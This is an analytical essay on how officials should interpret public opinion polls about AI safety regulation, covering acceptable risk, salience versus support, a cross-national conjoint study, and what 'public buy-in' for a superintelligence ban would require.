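The acceptable level of risk is a value judgement, but people who write safety rules also need facts about how large the risk is. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He describes how NASA managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure on the Space Shuttle, while engineers questioned by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated the chance at about 1 in 100. A poll could have shown whether Americans were willing to send seven astronauts up at odds of 1 in 100, but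 not which figure was right.

For AI that threatens the whole species, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on risk. But AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. If each model release counts as a flight, and companies release 100 powerful models a year, the limit allows a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster per year. If each chatbot conversation counts as a flight, and people have a billion a day, the limit allows 100 disasters a day.

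Few survey respondents could work this out, but they can compare AI with things they know. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, about 73% wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. An official can learn much more from that result about the caution people want than from a probability, although the survey asked respondents to support or oppose this approach, not to choose among several.

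People are often the best judges of which burdens they would mind. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), a Gallup report, finds that seven in ten Americans oppose the construction of an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who are strongly opposed. But a national poll reaches few of the people who would live next to one. If 1% of the population lives near a planned site, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten of them. And officials who want to know who pays for the extra electricity should check electricity bills rather than opinion polls.

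Surveys can also show whom people trust to make decisions about AI. Quinnipiac University found in September 2026 that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the course of advanced AI, about half chose scientific organisations of some kind. Many respondents apparently want specialists to have a large say, and replacing technical advice with poll results would go against that preference.

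### When public alarm reflects values and when it reflects mistakes

Researchers and lawyers have argued for decades over how far regulators should follow the public's view of risk. Slovic, who studied why people dread nuclear power, thinks the public's idea of risk is richer than the experts' because it includes legitimate concerns that expert estimates often omit, such as whether people chose the risk and whether those who bear it also benefit.

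He adds that experts make value judgements too, sometimes without noticing. One of his examples is American coal mining between 1950 and 1970, when accidental deaths fell per million tons of coal but rose slightly per thousand miners. Reporting only one of these figures is a value judgement about whose risk counts, because the first measures deaths against the coal the country gets and the second measures the risk to miners.

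Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, argued the opposite in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He described a dispute over the last stage of cleaning up a waste dump in New Hampshire, which would cost $9.3 million. No children played at the site, because it was a swamp, but the extra work would increase the number of days a year on which children could safely eat small amounts of the soil from 70 to 245.

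Breyer thought that public alarm, strict laws from Congress and cautious guesses by regulators were reinforcing one another, and that money spent this way could have saved many more lives elsewhere. He proposed a small group of experienced civil servants, partly insulated from politics, who would set priorities across agencies.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a psychological reason for distrusting alarm. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) and earlier work, he argues that when a danger stirs strong emotions, people focus on how bad it is and neglect how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, they would pay $1 and $18.

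Sunstein thinks governments should respond to people's values but not to their factual mistakes. Slovic is unlikely to want a law based on a mistake either. Much of their disagreement is about whether a frightened person's answer expresses values or a factual mistake.

A pollster can test whether demand for AI rules comes from a factual mistake or from a value by correcting the facts and asking again. Suppose someone wants strict rules because they believe a chatbot has already caused a nuclear accident. If they lose interest in the rules when they learn that this is false, their demand came from the mistake. If they still want the rules because no company asked their permission before putting them at risk, they are expressing a value. A split-ballot experiment that gives a random half of the sample the correct information would show roughly how much of the demand depends on the error.

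Slovic's argument is therefore a good reason to consult the public about how much risk is acceptable and who should bear the burdens, but it gives no reason to trust the public's estimates of probability. It also doesn't settle whose values officials should follow when people disagree, as egalitarians and individualists do about climate change.

Breyer's argument depends on having a good estimate of the risk to compare with the public's alarm. Toxicologists could say how much soil a child could safely eat, so he could compare the clean-up with other ways to spend the money. Nobody can do the same calculation for an AI catastrophe, and the AI researchers whose median answer was 5% didn't treat the danger as negligible. Price adds that when the possible harm is this large, people who dismiss it need to be much more certain they are right than people who raise it.

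Following public opinion could also lead to too little protection, the opposite of what Breyer feared. When campaigners tested messages on Americans, jobs and children ranked first and existential risk ranked last. That ranking is sensible if the specialists who fear a catastrophe are wrong, but if they are right, a government that followed it would spend too little on prevention. Officials can't learn from the poll whether the specialists are right, so they still need an independent estimate of the danger.

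Insulating experts from politics makes most sense when they are producing that estimate. The civil servants Breyer proposed would still have had to choose whether to measure risk by deaths per ton mined or deaths per miner, and they would have had no more right than the miners to make that choice.

### Should officials follow opinions that people barely hold?

The political scientist Robert Dahl considered a government's continuing responsiveness to its citizens' preferences a key characteristic of democracy. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) add the practical argument that people are more likely to trust and comply with regulation that matches their preferences, and that such regulation lasts longer.

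The point about compliance is weaker for AI safety than for areas like taxes or vaccination, which need millions of people to cooperate. A rule on testing powerful models needs a few companies to cooperate, and their lawyers' opinion of it matters more than the average citizen's. Lundgren and Tallberg also measured preferences, not compliance, so this part of their case relies on other research. The point about durability is stronger, because a later government can more easily repeal a rule that few people want.

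The strongest democratic argument for consulting the public is that people whom a company's model could kill, and who never agreed to that risk, have a claim to be heard about it, even if the rules would work just as well without their input.

Sceptics reply that many of these people have no opinion on the matter. If respondents make up their answers on the spot, an official who follows them isn't representing the public, and may be representing whoever wrote the question. Polls on California's SB 1047 show that this danger is real. The bill was 40 points ahead when one side's pollster described it and 18 points behind when the other side's did.

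Random guessing can't explain every large majority, though. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards and 9% opposed them. If people without an opinion had picked a side at random, about half of them would have opposed the standards. Since only 9% were opposed, at most about 18% could have been guessing, and at least 77% of the sample would have held a real opinion in favour.

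But people without opinions don't always guess evenly. They may say yes out of politeness, or because "safety" sounds good, and this calculation can't detect that. Two better tests are whether support holds up across several wordings and whether the same people give the same answer months later. Broad support for caution has held up fairly well across wordings, but support for particular bills and for a complete stop has not.

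Officials should therefore give more weight to public opinion on the aims of AI safety rules than on their details. They can reasonably conclude from surveys that most people want someone other than the developers to check that AI is safe, but it would make little sense to ask the public whether a rule should apply to models trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 computing operations.

Officials aren't always much better informed than the public. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 52% of the local elected officials surveyed felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. The share who wanted AI regulated rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. These surveys covered town and county officials around the time of ChatGPT's release, so members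 of Congress today may feel better informed. Still, if such quick changes are a sign that the public's opinions are weak, the same applies to politicians' opinions.

### Why 80% support may move few votes

Support is the side people take on an issue, and salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues. A policy can have overwhelming support even when the issue ranks very low among people's concerns.

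Gallup (2026) measures salience by asking Americans the open-ended question "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In the *Most Important Problem* table, which runs to September 2026, 26% named the government and 17% the cost of living. The table does not list AI separately, and only 1% named the advancement of computers or technology.

Other surveys from the midterm year had similar results. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked voters in July which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about, economic issues led by a wide margin. At the election in November, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). In a spring survey of senior congressional staff, reported in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*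 (2026), 93% expected inflation to be among the three issues that would matter most to voters, and 6% expected AI or data centres to be.

Some polls seem to contradict this. Gizmodo reports that Blue Rose Research found AI to be a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of midterm voters, though not the most important issue.

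These results can all be true. An issue can outrank guns and abortion and still come far behind the cost of living. A voter can call ten things a major factor, but Gallup asks for the most important problem, so a respondent would name AI only if they ranked it above everything else. And people who had a data centre in mind were probably thinking about one that might be built near them, not about AI escaping human control.

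Low salience makes it hard to turn support into votes. Suppose 80% of voters support a safety rule, 15% oppose it and 5% have no view, and a candidate comes out in favour. If one in 100 supporters switches to her because of it, she gains 0.8% of the vote. But if one in ten opponents abandons her, perhaps because they work in the industry, she loses 1.5%, which leaves her worse off overall.

She may gain nothing even if supporters care more than this. If her rival also backs the rule, it gives voters no reason to prefer her, and if the people who care most already vote for her party, backing the rule wins her no new votes from them.

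Low salience doesn't make the rule a bad idea. Very few people would name aircraft maintenance as the country's most important problem, but most would be horrified if the government stopped inspecting planes. Politicians can use salience to estimate how much reward or punishment to expect from voters, and it can rise quickly after an accident. Support is the more relevant measure for an official deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

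### What people choose when they can't have everything

Most polls on AI rules let respondents ask for safety without giving anything up. Lundgren and Tallberg made respondents choose in a study published in July 2026. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare, and picked one proposal from each pair. A computer randomly chose three features of every proposal: whether it aimed to strengthen innovation or people's safety, whether governments or technology firms wrote it, and whether it applied nationally or internationally. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects a proposal's chance of being picked.

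Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety roughly 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation roughly 44%, a gap of about 12 percentage points. Their preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large.

The 12-point difference understates how strongly respondents preferred safety when choosing between a safety proposal and an innovation proposal. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the result. In the other 57%, respondents must have chosen the safety proposal about 61% of the time, since 0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × 61% is roughly 56%.

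Safety's 61% is a clear lead, but it is well below the 86% who supported safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll. It also doesn't mean that 61% of people put safety first. If 21% always chose safety and everyone else ignored it, safety would win 21% of choices plus half of the remaining 79%, or about 61%. The same average could come from a small group with firm priorities or a large group with mild ones.

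Respondents also rated each proposal separately, and even the less popular features got average ratings above the middle of the scale. So although people prefer safety to innovation when they have to choose, they also like rules that promote innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg's conclusion that American policy is misaligned with public preferences is therefore a little too strong. The American respondents put safety ahead of innovation, but they had no clear preference between national and international rules, and nobody asked them to judge actual American policy.

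The preference for safety is the most reliable result. It appeared for all three uses of AI and was clearly present in every country except China, where it could have been chance. It didn't depend noticeably on which topic came first. But the preference for government over firms was 3 to 4 points stronger on the second and third topics than on the first. Since that preference was only about 3 points overall, most of it may be an order effect.

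The researchers also found signs of careless answering. About 39% of respondents failed a difficult attention check, and respondents chose the first proposal 55.8% of the time. Because the computer assigned the proposals' features at random, this tendency to choose the first one favoured safety and innovation equally. The preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed the check.

Unlike ordinary polls, the study gives people who write rules evidence of what the public would put first. It doesn't show how much innovation people would give up, because none of the proposals included a stated trade-off. The phrase "people's safety" may also be more appealing than "technological innovation" because it mentions people, although all respondents read about both the benefits and the risks of AI beforehand.

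A more useful version would ask people to choose between proposals with different delays and reductions in risk. One proposal might delay new models by six months and halve the chance of a major accident, while another might delay them by two years and cut the chance by 90%. Experts would have to supply realistic figures. The answers would then show which combinations people prefer, without anyone having to invent a probability.

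### What would count as "strong public buy-in"?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The statement, as quoted by Hardin, would keep the ban until there is both a broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". It doesn't define either condition.

In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi, who signed the statement, describes the argument that followed. Dean Ball, the sceptic who had helped write a joint poll on SB 1047, objected that any concrete version of the policy would be much less pleasant to sign. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, replied that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

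That is a fair defence of a petition. But if the statement became law, someone would have to decide on a particular day whether the public had bought in.

The institute's own survey can't be used to answer that question. It found that 64% of respondents opposed superhuman AI, at least until it is safe, and thezvi takes this as agreement with the statement. But the survey had no question about public buy-in, and the 30% who said "never" want something stricter than the statement proposes.

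The survey does suggest what might happen if scientists reached a consensus. About 16% of respondents already accepted development, and another 34% would accept it after confirmation that it was safe, for a total of 50%. Acceptance could reach 70% if the 20% who were ambiguous or chose none of the answers also agreed. If the "never" group didn't change their minds, a two-thirds threshold would require the consent of 95% of everyone else, so the choice of threshold could decide the outcome.

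Before anyone knew the results, a legislature would have to settle at least four matters.

The survey question should describe the decision as it stands at the time, including who would build the system, under what rules, what most scientists have concluded and why some disagree. People should choose between "keep the ban", "lift the ban" and "not sure", instead of agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. Supporters and opponents of the ban could write several versions together, varying the order of the arguments and giving the remaining risk both as a percentage and as 1 in X. Only the version with the lowest support should count, so that nobody could win by choosing favourable words.

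"Strong" support must mean more than a bare majority. One reasonable threshold is 60% of all adults, counting unsure people as not having consented. With 2,000 people per version, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/2,000), or about 2.1 points, so measured support would have to reach just over 62% to exceed the threshold by the margin of error.

A single poll might happen to follow an exciting product launch or a reassuring speech, so pollsters should interview the same people at least three times over a year. Suppose 65% favour lifting the ban each time. If people's opinions are firm, about 65% will say yes in all three interviews. If they answer at random each time, with a 65% chance of saying yes, only 27% (0.65³) will. Each poll would report 65% support in both cases, but only firm support should count as "buy-in".

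Pollsters should use a probability sample, because people who volunteer for online surveys may have unusual views of technology. Deciding which public to sample is harder, since a superintelligence built in California could affect people in India as much as Americans, and preferences differ between countries. If everyone at risk must consent, someone has to decide whether to pool opinion worldwide or give each country a veto, and no survey can settle that.

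A deliberative poll could then show whether people's support lasts after they study the issue more closely. Even together, these surveys would show only that people were willing to accept the risk as described to them, not whether the scientists were right. A vote in a legislature or a referendum would still be a better way of giving consent, because people can hold legislators to account, or at least know that their answer counts in a referendum.

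One of thezvi's readers asks whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, has ever met these two conditions. Few probably have, since people tend to accept new technologies after trying them. But people who regretted buying a mobile phone could stop using it. Supporters of the ban think a mistake with superintelligence might be permanent, and if they are right, it makes sense to ask for consent first.

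Requiring public support also gives companies a reason to manufacture it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, remembers people there talking about the need to sell the public on artificial general intelligence so that the public would let them build it. Campaigners against building it would have just as much reason to frighten people.

Finally, the statement requires public buy-in to lift the ban but not to impose it. Its supporters can defend this with Price's argument that wrongly dismissing a catastrophic risk is worse than wrongly taking it seriously. But Ball worries that a global ban would need an organisation with dangerous powers. Anyone who shares that worry has good reason to want strong public consent to impose the ban too. In the institute's survey, only a third of people wanted exactly this kind of conditional ban, which is well short of the standard above.

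### Six checks for an official with a poll

Officials rarely have time to commission a year of surveys, but they can answer the questions below in a few minutes. The right-hand column applies the questions to Quinnipiac's finding that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

| Check | Quinnipiac's 86% |
|---|---|
| Which judgement does the question address? | Whether to put safety standards ahead of speed. It doesn't address how likely a disaster is or whether the standards would prevent one. |
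| What did people have to give up? | Speed, which most Americans already think AI has too much of. The question mentioned no higher prices or delayed medicines. |
| What else could they have chosen? | Only to oppose the standards. They couldn't choose weaker rules, stricter rules or a different regulator. |
| Who asked, and who answered? | A university with no bill to promote, which polls by calling random phone numbers. |
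| Does a differently designed question agree? | Yes on direction, but safety beat innovation by only about 61% to 39% in the forced-choice study. |
| Would people vote on it? | Few would, judging by the 1% who call technology the most important problem. |

The official can tell a minister that a requirement for independent safety standards would probably meet little public opposition, and that most people won't mind if it slows the companies down. But they can't say that the public has endorsed a particular standard, or that people would still support it if it delayed their medicines. If the industry threatens to campaign against the minister, the 86% doesn't guarantee that voters will support the minister.
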